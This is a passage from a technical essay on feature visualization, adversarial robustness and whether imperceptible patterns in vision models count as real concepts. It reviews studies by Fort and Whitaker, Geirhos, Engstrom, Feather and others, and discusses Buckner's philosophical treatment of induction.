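Other image priors restrict the search more directly. A frequency penalty discourages differences between neighboring pixels, though it also suppresses real detail such as edges. Transformation robustness shifts, rotates or rescales the image slightly at each step, so a pattern must still produce a high score after these changes. A learned prior uses a model trained on real images to keep the search among realistic pictures. *Feature Visualization* arranges these methods on a spectrum from unrestricted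 search to choosing real photographs. Stronger priors make the pictures more realistic but are more likely to add things that only accompany what the neuron detects.

### Searching at several resolutions

In *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, Fort and Whitaker (2025) produced recognizable pictures without a learned prior. They used CLIP models to search for images that match a text such as "a photo of a volcanic eruption in Iceland", without retraining the models or attaching an image generator. CLIP models convert images and text into lists of numbers so that matching pairs get similar lists. They can serve as classifiers if we compare an image with the name of each class.

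Instead of adjusting one grid of pixels, the search adjusts grids of many sizes at once, from a single color value for the whole image up to 224 by 224 pixels. With P_r for the grid of size r, the image is

I = ½ + ½ · tanh( sum over r of P_r, enlarged to 224 × 224 )

The tanh function keeps every pixel value between 0 and 1.

This gives broad shapes an advantage. Suppose the score has a slope of 0.001 with respect to each pixel in one color channel. The single value in the coarsest grid affects all 50,176 pixels of that channel, so its slope is about 50, ignoring the tanh. A gradient step on that value therefore changes every pixel about 50,000 times as much as a step on the pixels themselves. If the slopes alternate in sign from pixel to pixel, as in a checkerboard, they cancel in the coarse grids and only the finest grid changes.

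The search took 100 steps and averaged the score over 32 copies of the image, each with random noise and a random shift of up to 56 pixels. Optimizing the pixels directly produced the usual noise. Adding the random changes and averaging over three CLIP models produced some structure, but the picture became coherent only with the grids of several sizes. A single CLIP model could give good results, although some worked badly for no obvious reason. The energy in the finished pictures fell with frequency roughly as it does in natural images.

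*Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) reports that searching directly for a high-scoring image on ordinary CLIP models mainly produced noise, but optimizing many altered copies of an image together could produce meaningful pictures. Robustly trained CLIP models gave clearer pictures with both methods.

These experiments show that optimizing an image against an ordinary model can produce more than noise. A preference for broad shapes contains no information about volcanoes, so the recognizable content must come largely from CLIP. But the grids don't exclude noise, since the finest one can represent any image on its own. Fort and Whitaker accept that both natural images and noise-like patterns are predictive of CLIP's representation, and they have no full theory of why their search avoids the noise. Their pictures show what one particular search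 finds in 100 steps, and the highest-scoring image could look different.

### The model's concept or the prior's?

In *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, Fort and Whitaker also usually subtracted some of an image's score for the phrase "Optical Character Recognition" to get better pictures. Without this correction, CLIP can favor images that spell out the requested subject, because an image containing the written word "volcano" can match the text "volcano" very well. The correction makes the picture look more like a volcano to us, but it also removes evidence that the model responds to writing.

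Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that if a standard model relies on non-robust features, a prior that makes its explanations look sensible hides features the model uses. We therefore cannot expect an explanation of such a model to be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model. They concluded that getting both would require changing how models are trained.

A strong prior can hide even a large difference between models. Suppose a learned prior matches the distribution p(x) in the two-feature example exactly, and we search for the input that maximizes log P(+1 | x) + log p(x). For three classifiers, the table compares this input with the highest-scoring input of length 1.

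| Features the classifier uses | Length 1, no prior | With learned prior |
|---|---|---|
| Both | (0.025, 1.0) | (1, 0.1) |
| Only fine | (0, 1) | (1, 0.1) |
| Only coarse | (1, 0) | (1.17, 0.1) |

With the prior, all three pictures look like ordinary members of class +1, so we could not tell from them that one classifier ignores the animal's shape and another ignores its texture. Without the prior, the inputs look like static, but each points exactly in the direction of its classifier's weights, so in this example they describe the classifiers more faithfully. Rescaling each feature separately, as in the previous calculation, would not hide the difference the way the prior does, because a classifier that ignores the coarse feature gives it a gradient of zero in any units.

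Tests of recent methods suggest that how recognizable the images are depends heavily on how much information about real images the search uses. Görgün and colleagues compared four methods on networks trained on ImageNet. "Fourier", the method from *Feature Visualization*, searches with waves. MACO fixes each wave's strength at its value in a typical image and adjusts only how the waves line up. DeepInversion also matches statistics of the network's internal activity. Instead of maximizing, VITAL, their own method, adjusts an image until the activity it causes in several layers has the same distribution as that caused by real photographs of the class.

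They measured how often the network under study gave the finished image the intended label, and how often a separate CLIP model did.

| Method | ResNet50, own label | ResNet50, CLIP's label | ViT-L-16, own label | ViT-L-16, CLIP's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier | 21.3% | 6.7% | 25.3% | 1.7% |
| MACO | 29.4% | 12.9% | 44.3% | 3.9% |
| DeepInversion | 100.0% | 29.9% | – | – |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 66.6% | 99.8% | 68.2% |
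| Real photographs | – | 69.1% | – | 64.8% |

The Fourier and MACO images were meant to maximize a network's score for one class, but that same network often gave them a different label. As with the hartebeest and impala, raising one class's raw score can raise another's even more. These results also show that standard priors do not reliably produce recognizable pictures on larger, more recent networks.

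VITAL's images were about as recognizable to CLIP as real photographs, and 58 participants in a user study found them easier to interpret than the alternatives. But the method starts with photographs of the class and copies the activity they cause in the network. A good picture of a dog shows that the network's layers preserve enough information to reconstruct one, but it doesn't show what raises the "dog" score most. VITAL can also weight each part of the activity by its estimated relevance to the chosen neuron, which helps remove backgrounds that merely accompany the object. For class outputs, though, its main results come from matching the photographs.

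Görgün and colleagues criticize the use of image generators as priors because it is unclear which parts of a picture come from the network and which from the generator. Their own reference photographs raise the same problem to a lesser degree. So does the way the field chooses its methods, because researchers tend to keep techniques that produce pictures they can understand.

### Can we trust feature visualizations?

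In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) tested whether pictures made this way explain how a network handles ordinary images. They call a visualization method unreliable if someone can change the picture for a unit without changing the unit's behavior on relevant test data. Maximizing inputs are unreliable by this standard, since capping the fine feature turned static into a nearly normal image without affecting accuracy.

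They showed that the same can happen in a real network by adding a small "fooling circuit" to Inception-V1, an ImageNet classifier. Suppose unit F responds to feathers and unit D to donuts. A detector E outputs 1 for natural images and 0 for the synthetic images that occur during a search. The new unit computes

A = ReLU(D − k·E) + ReLU(F − k·(1 − E))

where k is a very large number and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. On a photograph, the first term vanishes and A equals F. During a search, the second term vanishes and A equals D. The unit therefore responds to feathers in photographs, but its visualization shows a donut. Replacing the pictures for the whole last layer in this way lowered the network's accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

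They also manipulated visualizations without the detector, by adding components that stay at zero until a unit's activation exceeds the highest value seen on natural images. Visualizations usually exceed that value by a wide margin. All 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50 then produced nearly the same picture, and accuracy on ImageNet did not change. The manipulation works because, as in the two-feature example, the search goes beyond the range of the data.

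Their other experiment used an unmodified network, Inception-V1. They compared the activity that a class visualization caused in each layer with the activity caused by photographs of the same class. On their scale, 1 meant as similar as two photographs of the same class, and 0 meant as similar as photographs of different classes. The similarity was close to 0 through roughly the first two-thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. So in most layers, a "cat" visualization and a cat photograph caused activity about as different as a pizza photograph and a cat photograph would.

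A faithful visualization may differ from a photograph because it can leave out the grass and furniture that cat photographs share but the "cat" output may not need. That could explain a similarity below 1, but it is less convincing for values near 0 in layers that respond to parts of objects, where a useful picture of a cat should have something in common with real cats. The network did not process the pictures in this test normally, even though they already used the image priors from *Feature Visualization*. However, the test covers only one network and one method, and Geirhos and colleagues present it as a check that a good method must pass, without claiming that passing is enough.

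They also proved that if all we know about a network is its highest- and lowest-scoring inputs, no method can guarantee correct predictions about how it scores other inputs. In general, we cannot even tell whether a new input will score closer to the maximum or the minimum. This remains true for weighted sums of more than one number if each number is limited to its own range, as pixel values are.

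Two different weighted sums can have the same highest- and lowest-scoring inputs. Let each number range from −1 to 1, and compare the scores x₁ + 40x₂ and 40x₁ + x₂. Both are highest at (1, 1), with a value of 41, and lowest at (−1, −1), with a value of −41. But at (1, −1), the first is −39 and the second is 39. When each pixel is limited separately, the highest-scoring input shows only the sign of each weight, whereas under the earlier limit on total length it showed the weights' proportions. The theorem rules out a guarantee for arbitrary functions, but it does not show that visualizations of trained networks are usually misleading, so the layer-by-layer comparison matters more in practice.

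Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualizations to suggest hypotheses, not to confirm them, and combining them with real images. *Probing the Probes* (2025) visualizes directions in a network's internal activity that are meant to represent concepts such as "cat", "boat" and "pool table". A search with random transformations produced exaggerated features related to each concept, which the paper takes as a sign of some alignment between the directions and the concepts. The visualizations also agreed with the real images that best matched each direction. That agreement is stronger evidence than the visualizations alone, because the real images lie within the range where the network learned to make predictions.

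## Does robust training bring the model's features closer to human ones?

An image prior changes only the search, so the prior may be the reason a picture is recognizable. Another experiment is to change the model through robust training and search without a prior. Robust training discourages reliance on fragile patterns, so if those patterns produce the static, the same search on a robust model should give a different picture.

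In the two-feature example, it does. Robust training with an L2 budget of 0.2 lowered the weights on the coarse and fine features from 1 and 40 to about 0.83 and 0.47. The highest-scoring input of length 1 therefore moves from (0.025, 1.0) to

x* = (0.87, 0.49)

The coarse value is now close to the class average of 1. A person who perceives only the coarse feature would therefore see an ordinary member of class +1 and would not notice that the fine value is still about five times the class average.

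### The same search on a robust network

Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, trained standard and robust ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet and Restricted ImageNet. The robust training allowed image changes up to an L2 distance of 3, which is about 2 steps per pixel value on the usual 0-to-255 scale if spread evenly over a 224-by-224 image. They then searched for images that maximize a single activation in the next-to-last layer, starting from photographs or noise. The search took 200 gradient steps and used no image prior. Its nominal L2 limit of 1,000 had no effect, because two images of this size can differ by at most about 388.

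In the standard network, images optimized to maximize a single feature looked meaningless and often still resembled the starting image. In the robust network, maximizing a given feature produced the same recognizable pattern, such as stripes or red limbs, from different starting images. These patterns also appeared in the test photographs that activated the feature most, which is stronger evidence than the synthetic images alone.

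The researchers also adjusted a source image until its representation matched that of a target image, using the method that produced the robust and non-robust datasets. The adjusted image usually still looked like the source with the standard network, but came to look like the target with the robust one, even for kinds of objects absent from the training data.

When Engstrom and colleagues required the image to stay close to the source, they could still closely match the target's representation in the standard network. They could not do so in the robust network until they allowed changes far larger than the limit used in training. Training against tiny changes had therefore altered how the network responded to large ones.

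Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, ran the search on class labels. Starting from an image x₀, they looked for the image x that minimizes

L(x, y), subject to ‖x − x₀‖₂ ≤ ε

where y is the desired class. For ImageNet, they took 60 steps of size 1 within a budget of 40. The resulting pictures were varied and recognizable. On Restricted ImageNet they also started from photographs and took 500 steps toward another class within a budget of 300, which again gave pictures that resembled the target class.

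The ImageNet pictures beat BigGAN, a leading image generator at the time, on the Inception Score, an automatic measure based on another classifier's predictions. They scored 259, compared with 233 for BigGAN and 332 for real training images. However, the pictures are essentially adversarial examples, which tend to fool other classifiers too, so this score may overstate their quality. They did much worse than BigGAN on a measure that compares the statistics of generated and real images, scoring 36.0 to BigGAN's 7.4, where lower is better.

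These results are the closest so far to the test Kokotajlo proposed, and they look encouraging for robust models. They are not conclusive, though, because each search stopped after a fixed number of steps, and a longer one might find a stranger image with a higher score. The ImageNet searches also had some help from their starting points, unlike the searches of Engstrom and colleagues. Santurkar and colleagues drew each x₀ from a bell-shaped distribution fitted to photographs of the desired class, so it already had roughly the right colors and blurry shapes.

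### What this rules out

The model must contribute much of the static, which counts against the view that static is purely an artifact of the search. Both kinds of network had the same architecture, including the strided convolutions that cause checkerboards, and the search was the same. Only the training differed. If gradient steps on raw pixels were enough to produce static, it would have appeared on the robust networks too.

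On the artifact reading, the static could also come from model behavior that no data constrained, and these experiments do not rule that out. Robust training drives the weight on the always-black pixel to zero, because an attacker can exploit that weight and it does not improve predictions. It also reduces the weight on the fine feature, which is a real regularity in the data. We therefore cannot tell from a robust model's clean picture whether the earlier static came from predictive patterns, faults or both.

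### The cost in accuracy

The accuracy of the networks trained by Engstrom and colleagues shows what robustness cost in 2019.

| Data | Training | Clean photographs | L2 attack, budget 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet | Standard | 98.01% | 4.74% |
| Restricted ImageNet | Robust | 92.39% | 81.91% |
| ImageNet | Standard | 76.13% | 0.13% |
| ImageNet | Robust | 57.90% | 35.16% |

On the full ImageNet, robust training lowered accuracy on clean photographs by 18 percentage points. The alien-concept reading predicts such a loss, since a model that gives up useful patterns should label fewer photographs correctly. But robust training is also a harder problem that needs more data and larger networks, so we cannot attribute the whole loss to discarded patterns. A network can also generate good pictures without high accuracy. The robust network that Santurkar and colleagues used to generate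 ImageNet pictures labeled only 45% of photographs correctly.

Training against smaller perturbations makes the trade-off with accuracy less severe. *MAGIC* (2022), a paper on image synthesis, uses a "quasi-robust" classifier trained this way to keep accuracy high while still generating images.

Researchers usually compare robust models on CIFAR-10 using AutoAttack, a combination of attacks, with an L∞ budget of 8/255. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues raised the record for accuracy under attack from about 71% to 73.71%, with 93.68% accuracy on clean images. They trained on 500 million samples, most of them made by image generators. The best standard models label nearly all clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, so a gap remained even on this small task. The title of *Solving adversarial examples requires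 solving exponential misalignment* (2026) indicates that adversarial examples were still an unsolved problem that year.

Bartoldson and colleagues also trained hundreds of networks to measure how robust accuracy grows with model size, the amount of data and the quality of the generated images. Their fitted curves level off near 90%, even with unlimited data of perfect quality. Reaching that level would require about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, which they estimate 25,000 of the fastest chips of the time would take roughly 3,000 years to perform.

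### Attacked images that people also get wrong

The ceiling of 90% might reflect a weakness of the networks or a flaw in the test. To find out, Bartoldson and colleagues had three members of the research team and GPT-4 label the 2,629 attacked images that their best model got wrong. The people were right about 64% of the time on average. Assuming they would have labeled all the other attacked images correctly, their accuracy on the whole test would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling for networks.

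The researchers classified 727 of these images as invalid, meaning they no longer clearly showed the labeled object. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four labelers got it right, or if one did so with high confidence. For 39% of the invalid images, the model and a majority of the labelers gave the same wrong answer. Excluding the invalid images raises the model's accuracy to 79.49% and estimated human accuracy to 96.46%.

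The human figure comes from only three colleagues, and the attacks targeted the network, so it does not show how people would fare against attacks designed for them. The deceptive images are still informative because fooling this robust network sometimes required changing an image until people also saw the wrong object, whereas changes that people ignore are usually enough to fool a standard network.

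### Do people respond to ordinary adversarial patterns?

Several experiments have tested whether people are as insensitive to these patterns as the alien-concept reading implies. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, used models adapted to mimic the first stages of human vision to make adversarial examples that transferred strongly between vision models. These images influenced the answers of people who saw them only briefly.

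Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, tested whether people could predict how a machine would label adversarial images. The images included television static, collages of features, handwritten digits, photographs and three-dimensional objects. People's choices among possible labels reliably agreed with the machine's. They conclude that people and machines share, or can share, some of the features they associate with a label.

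However, a person can guess a machine's label without seeing the object in the image. Someone who must choose between "baseball" and "remote control" for a white image with red stitching will choose "baseball" without thinking the image shows one. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) found that agreement between people and the network was weak and varied widely across people and images. They attributed what remained to educated guesses from superficial features such as color, helped by the short list of answers. In five further experiments, they varied the choice of images, the possible answers, the attack and the network's training data. Agreement fell to near chance when they controlled for these factors.

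*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) avoided much of this problem by using perturbations too small to suggest an answer. In the most telling experiment, participants saw two versions of the same photograph side by side, for as long as they liked. An attack had pushed one version toward, say, "cat" and the other toward "truck". In some blocks of trials, participants chose the version that looked more like a cat, and in others the version that looked more like a truck. Someone who always preferred the cleaner or sharper version could not be right in both.

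The 389 participants chose the version that the networks favored about 5 to 7 percentage points more often than chance, averaged over perturbations of 2 to 16 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale. At the smallest size, they chose it on 52% of trials, while a neural network not used to make the images chose it on 85.3%. A related experiment gave a similar result when the alternative image had the same perturbation flipped from left to right, which keeps its size and most of its statistics.

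In another experiment, 38 people briefly viewed attacked images with a perturbation of up to 32, followed by a flickering pattern that cut processing short. They wrongly chose the attacker's class 4 to 9 percentage points more often than when the perturbation was turned upside down. Part of that increase may have come from the perturbation covering useful details, since errors also rose somewhat when people had unlimited time.

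People are therefore slightly sensitive to these patterns. Veerabadran and colleagues attribute this to subtle statistical regularities in natural images that influence both people and networks. But small perturbations that determine a network's answer only slightly bias people's choices when they would otherwise choose almost at random. People rarely mislabeled single attacked images, even at the largest perturbation size used in the side-by-side experiments.

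### Using a robust network to change what people see

Altered images affect people far more when a robust network guides the alterations. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, altered photographs with four ResNet-50 networks that differed only in training. One had standard training, and the other three had robust training with L2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10. In the main comparisons, the alterations had L2 budgets of up to 30. For scale, two ImageNet pictures typically differ by about 130, and random noise of size 30 does not stop people from recognizing an object.

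The 119 participants, recruited online, saw each picture for a fifth of a second and then chose one of nine categories, such as "dog", "bird" and "crab". The researchers corrected for how often each person answered regardless of the picture.

When alterations guided by the network trained with a budget of 3 were designed only to make the original category unrecognizable, about 90% of people's answers at alteration size 30 no longer named that category. When the alterations were designed to suggest a particular new category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Alterations guided by the standard network barely changed people's answers and did not move them toward the target category. Blending in part of a real photograph of the target, up to the same limit, also had no effect.

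The result held for other starting pictures. The success rate was 55% for photographs from the internet and social media and 70% for uniform noise, although pictures made from noise were often unconvincing for some categories. Varying the viewing time from 0.1 to 0.8 seconds made little difference, so haste alone did not cause people's errors.

A change of size 30 is ten times the network's training budget. Spread evenly, it moves each value by about 20 on the scale of 0 to 255, and people can see it. The experiment is therefore better evidence that L2 distance measures human perception poorly than that human vision is fragile. A small L2 distance is enough to add convincing signs of a dog if the changes fall in the right places. The relevant result here is that robust networks found those places and the standard network did not.

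The match was incomplete. Perturbations had to be about twice as large to change people's answers as often as they changed those of a separately trained robust network. More robustness was not always better, since perturbations from the network trained with a budget of 10 changed human answers less efficiently than those from the network trained with a budget of 3.

Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, developed a way to directly attack the activity of neurons in the monkey visual system, and found the neurons about as susceptible to adversarial perturbations as robustly trained networks. Gaziv and colleagues report that the robust networks in this work also predicted which tiny changes would affect the neurons unusually strongly. These successful predictions suggest that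 the networks and neurons share some features. Equal susceptibility alone would be weak evidence of this, since two systems can be equally sensitive to different things. However, a change in a neuron's activity may not change what the animal sees.

### Images that only the network recognizes

These experiments all test whether people respond to the same features as a network. We can also test whether people ignore the same differences between inputs. A *model metamer* is an artificial input that causes nearly the same activity in a network as a natural image, even though the two can look completely different. *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) used such inputs for this test.

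1. Record the activity that a photograph causes at a chosen layer.
2. Start from random noise and adjust the pixels by gradient descent until the noise causes almost the same activity.
3. Keep the result only if the match is much closer than between two random photographs and the network gives both images the same label.
4. Show the result to people and ask them to choose among 16 categories.

If the network discards only details that don't matter to people, people should still recognize the object in a metamer. They did when the metamers were made from early layers. For the last layers of standard networks, recognition fell almost to chance, and many of the images looked like noise. Larger training sets, learning without labels and training that favors shape over texture did not solve the problem.

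People recognized metamers from robustly trained vision networks more often than those from standard ones in every comparison, though less often than natural images. Training with random perturbations of the same size did not have this effect. Adding a smoothness penalty to the search made the standard network's metamers more recognizable, but less so than robust training did. These experiments give more rigorous support to the results of Engstrom and colleagues, who matched representations in much the same way but did not measure recognition in a controlled experiment.

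But robustness itself did not explain the improvement. Across 26 vision networks, the more robust ones tended to have more recognizable metamers, with a correlation of 0.73, but this came mostly from the difference between networks with and without robust training. Among 25 robustly trained networks, the correlation was only 0.31 and not statistically significant. Two other modified networks resisted attacks about equally well, yet the one designed to avoid distortion when it shrinks an image had much more recognizable metamers than the one whose first stage was modeled on the visual cortex.

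This is possible because robustness and recognizable metamers are different kinds of agreement with people. A robust network gives the same label to images that look the same to people, whereas a network with recognizable metamers treats two images alike only if people would put them in the same category. A perfectly robust network could still treat a patch of static exactly like a cat, provided the static is far from every photograph.

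In the two-feature example, a classifier that uses only the coarse feature assigns the same score to (1, 0.1) and (1, 50). If people could see such an extreme fine value, they might call the second input unrecognizable. No attack with a budget of 0.2 would reveal this difference between the classifier and people.

Feather and colleagues found that other networks usually failed to recognize the metamers that people failed to recognize. Much of what a standard network ignores is therefore specific to that network. Both people and other networks found metamers from robustly trained networks easier to recognize, which suggests that robust training removes some of these network-specific differences.

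People might have similar peculiarities, with each person having metamers that nobody else recognizes. We can't test this because making such images would require access to a brain's full workings, so the comparison with networks is uneven. The researchers reply that several changes to the networks' training and architecture greatly reduced the peculiarities, so a system does not need them to recognize objects.

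### New concepts or fewer patterns?

Robust training may teach a network concepts that are more like ours, or it may only suppress patterns that people chose to rule out. Engstrom and colleagues describe robust training as a "human prior". People choose a set of input changes that don't affect their own perception, and the network is trained to ignore them too. By this logic, a network that ignores more of the changes we ignore will tend to use features like ours.

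In the two-feature example, suppression alone makes the robust classifier's maximizing input look like a member of the class. The robust classifier learned nothing about the animal's shape that the standard one lacked. The input looks better because the weight on the fine feature fell much more than the weight on the coarse feature, which fell slightly.

Deep networks could work the same way. A unit in a standard network's next-to-last layer might respond to both stripes and fragile patterns, like Goh's mixture of a robust feature with noise. A search for inputs that maximize the unit would then exaggerate the fragile patterns, and training that removed them would leave the response to stripes. The multi-resolution search described earlier supports this, because it produced recognizable pictures from ordinary CLIP models. At least those models had much of the human-like content without robust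 training.

*MAGIC* mentions both sides of this dispute in image synthesis research. Some researchers hold that robust training makes a network learn more high-level features, and others conjecture that it keeps the gradients closer to the directions in which real images vary. If the second view is right, robust training could improve the synthesized images without improving the network's concepts. In the two-feature example, robust training turned the gradient toward the line joining the class centers without adding any feature.

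Robust training has effects far beyond the small perturbations it uses, and suppressing non-robust features within that budget does not obviously explain them. Santurkar and colleagues trained their Restricted ImageNet classifier with perturbations up to a distance of 3.5, which changed what a search produced at 300. Robust training also made metamers more recognizable, although they are not part of its objective. In a linear classifier, such effects are expected because a lower weight applies everywhere. But a deep network could behave well near each photograph and arbitrarily elsewhere. Robustly trained networks usually don't, which suggests that the training reorganizes their features more broadly, even if it adds few new ones.

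The outcome also depends on which changes the network is trained to ignore. Feather and colleagues trained networks to recognize spoken words and attacked them either at the raw sound wave or at a later stage that represents the strength of each pitch over time. Attacks at the later stage produced more recognizable metamers. With a poorly chosen budget, robust training can teach a network to keep calling a picture a horse when it no longer looks like one to people. The invalid images of Bartoldson and colleagues show that some changes within 8/255 do affect what people see, and their preliminary results suggest that attacks during training create such images too.

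A robustly trained classifier may rely on features that people can see but that don't define the category. Santurkar and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs of horses and zebras to resist L∞ attacks, then used it to turn zebras into horses. The translation failed because the classifier appeared to associate "horse" with blue sky, a robust feature that helps separate the two sets of photographs but isn't part of what people mean by a horse. A classifier trained on the same photographs to resist L2 attacks gave more sensible results. The researchers attribute the failure to the narrow task, which a classifier can solve from the background without learning much about horses.

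The evidence suggests that robust training mainly suppresses non-robust features, and also reorganizes the network's features more broadly in ways researchers cannot yet explain. It makes the network rely more on things people can see, so some wrong concepts become easier to spot. For example, anyone can notice a blue sky where a horse should be, but the same mistake made with an invisible texture would look like static.

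## When does an imperceptible pattern count as a real concept?

When the maximizing input for "horse" looks like static, nobody can tell by looking whether the pattern behind it comes from horses or from the camera that photographed them. Whether the pattern is "real" depends on which of four meanings of the word we use.

1. The pattern predicts the label on fresh data from the same source.
2. It predicts the label on data from other sources, such as other photographers with other cameras.
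3. Different kinds of learner find it.
4. It reflects what makes the thing a member of its class.

The permuted-label experiment is mainly evidence of the first, because most of its test photographs came from the same collection as the training data. The similar score on CIFAR-10.1, whose photographs differ somewhat, is slight evidence of the second.

### A trace left by image compression

Suppose all the cat photographs come from one website and all the dog photographs from another, and the cat website compresses its JPEG files more heavily. JPEG compression divides a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and rounds off the fine detail in each. Heavier compression rounds more coarsely and leaves slight jumps in brightness where the blocks meet. People rarely notice these jumps, but a network can learn to identify cats by them. Testing the network on photographs held back from training would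 not expose the mistake, because they come from the same two websites.

This trace is real only in the first sense. It is useless on photographs from a third website that compresses every file equally. A contrastive learner would learn to ignore it if its training included recompressed copies of each picture. Compressing a photograph also does not change which animal it shows.

Suppose the fine feature in the two-feature example is this trace. On photographs from the original websites, the classifier with weights 1 and 40 is still right 98.7% of the time. On a new collection that uses both levels of compression equally often for both animals, its accuracy falls to 53.9%, while a classifier that uses only the coarse feature stays at 84.1%. If the fine feature had been the texture of the animals' fur, the first classifier's accuracy on the new collection would have stayed at 98.7%.

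The highest-scoring input of length 1 is (0.025, 1.0) in both cases, because the weights are the same. We therefore cannot learn from the static, or even from the weights, whether the pattern comes from the animal or the website.

heise online's *Smart Hans effect* reports a real case with a visible cue. A network that sorted lung X-rays by whether the patient had Covid-19 sometimes relied on notes at the edge of the image. Researchers found this with software that gives insight into a network's decisions. Such software is less helpful with an invisible trace, since it may highlight a part of the picture where people see nothing unusual.

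A pattern can pass the second and third tests and still fail the fourth. Green grass may predict "cow" in photographs from many sources, and many kinds of learner may pick it up, but a cow on a beach is still a cow. A strict version of the fourth test would exclude most of what people use to recognize animals, since a dog that loses its ears is still a dog. A more practical version would require the pattern to come from the animal itself.

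*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* makes the third sense into a definition. Let U(g, T) be the accuracy that learning method T reaches when it has only the feature g to learn from. The feature's true usefulness is then its worst result across all the methods:

min over T of U(g, T)

The paper motivates this with backdoor patterns, meaningless marks that can lead a classifier to a chosen label. The definition excludes a mark that helps only one kind of learner. It would still accept the grass, and it could reject a faint texture of real fur if one of the methods did not benefit from such fine detail.

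### Green, grue and the black pixel

In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner (2020) asks whether science should rely on patterns that predict well but that people cannot perceive. He starts from the experiments of Ilyas and colleagues, which he takes to show that many adversarial patterns are more than noise a network has memorized. He then connects these patterns to Nelson Goodman's new riddle of induction.

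Every emerald examined so far is green. Goodman defined "grue" to mean green before some time t or blue after it. If t is still in the future, every examined emerald is also grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore fit the evidence equally well, yet they make different predictions about emeralds after t. Goodman called predicates like "green" *projectible*, meaning that we can extend them from known cases to new ones. We still need to explain why "green" is projectible and "grue" is not.

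We can't reject grue just because its definition mentions a particular time. Someone who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" (blue before t or green after it) would define green as "grue before t, but bleen afterwards", so for them the definition of green would mention a time. Goodman concluded that we prefer green only because it is entrenched in our practices, which could be a historical accident.

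The always-black pixel raises the same problem. On every image in the data, x₁ + 10x₄ equals x₁, just as every examined emerald is both green and grue. We cannot determine from the data alone which function to trust on an image where that pixel is brighter. Similarly, the mixtures of a useful feature and noise that Goh constructed seem to Buckner as contrived as grue.

W. V. Quine replied to Goodman that we prefer green because evolution shaped human perception to respond to features that helped our ancestors survive. This gives us some reason to trust the similarities we notice. It gives us no such reason to trust adversarial patterns, because by definition they change a machine's answer without changing a person's.

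Buckner then points out that Quine gave a reason to trust the features we notice but no reason to reject the rest. Quine even expected mature sciences to gradually abandon our everyday sense of similarity in favor of whatever features produced the most successful theories. If patterns we can't perceive allow better prediction and control, a follower of Quine should accept them.

Like evolution, training selects features for their success, but only on the training data. The comparison therefore gives us reason to trust a network's features on photographs like those in the training data, but much less reason to trust them on an image that a search has moved far from that data.

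### Signal, noise or artifact

Buckner cautions against trusting every pattern that predicts a label. He argues that researchers had considered only random noise and real structure in the data, and had overlooked artifacts, which are systematic, reproducible patterns created by an interaction between an instrument and the world. A lens flare, for instance, helps locate a bright light, but its shape depends on the lens as much as on the light.

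Human perception can also produce artifacts. While living in Germany, Buckner experienced visual migraine auras only when he cycled through a certain forest on sunny days, probably because light flickered through the trees. The auras perfectly predicted that he was in the forest, even though they were not a feature of the forest itself.

His closest parallel to machine learning is the Gibbs phenomenon, which arises when we approximate a sudden jump by adding up smooth waves. For a signal that alternates between −1 and 1, the sum of the first five waves rises to about 1.18 just after each upward jump. With 125 waves the peak is still about 1.18, but it lies 25 times closer to the jump. No finite number of waves removes this overshoot. We can use it to locate the jump, but we would get the signal's height wrong if we took the overshoot as part of the signal.

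Whether the overshoot is a problem depends on its use. In a heartbeat recording, it could help separate the phases of the beat, but using its height to set a pacemaker's voltage could be a serious mistake. Buckner therefore admits that "artifact" is hard to define, since a pattern may be an error for one purpose and useful evidence for another.

His artifacts differ from those in the artifact reading of maximizing inputs. A lens flare is informative about ordinary photographs, whereas the artifact reading holds that static is weak evidence of what a model uses on them. His argument concerns what we may conclude after a pattern has proved predictive. The classifier trained on permuted labels must have learned some regularity in real photographs, but that regularity could be a by-product of photographing deer, as a lens flare is a by-product of photographing a lamp.

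Buckner proposes several ways to find out. One is to sort non-robust features into types and discover which network designs produce each type. Researchers have already traced the checkerboards in artificially generated images to network design, and then learned to reduce them. In a shorter version for *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Buckner suggests discarding Goh's mixtures, because a more reliable feature can always replace them, and perhaps keeping the features that combine many weak ones. He calls these combined features robust, but Goh presented them as examples of useful features that are *not* robust.

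Another approach, triangulation, comes from sociology, where researchers study the same question with several imperfect methods and trust an answer that keeps coming up. For networks, this means checking whether many different learning methods find the same pattern. Agreement between two similar networks is weak evidence, because similar instruments can produce the same artifact. The tests with self-supervised learners come closer to the triangulation Buckner describes.

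Buckner's longer paper adds a causal test. Treating the migraine would not change the forest, so the aura fails the test. For the cat photographs, we could recompress the files and see that the animals don't depend on the trace. Buckner accepts that some sciences may have to do without such interventions.

### Patterns that only some observers can perceive

Buckner argues that a pattern may be a legitimate object of knowledge even if people never perceive it. Many animals have four types of color receptor, compared with three in most people. A patch of plumage that looks dull to us may be striking to another bird and may explain why a mating display succeeds.

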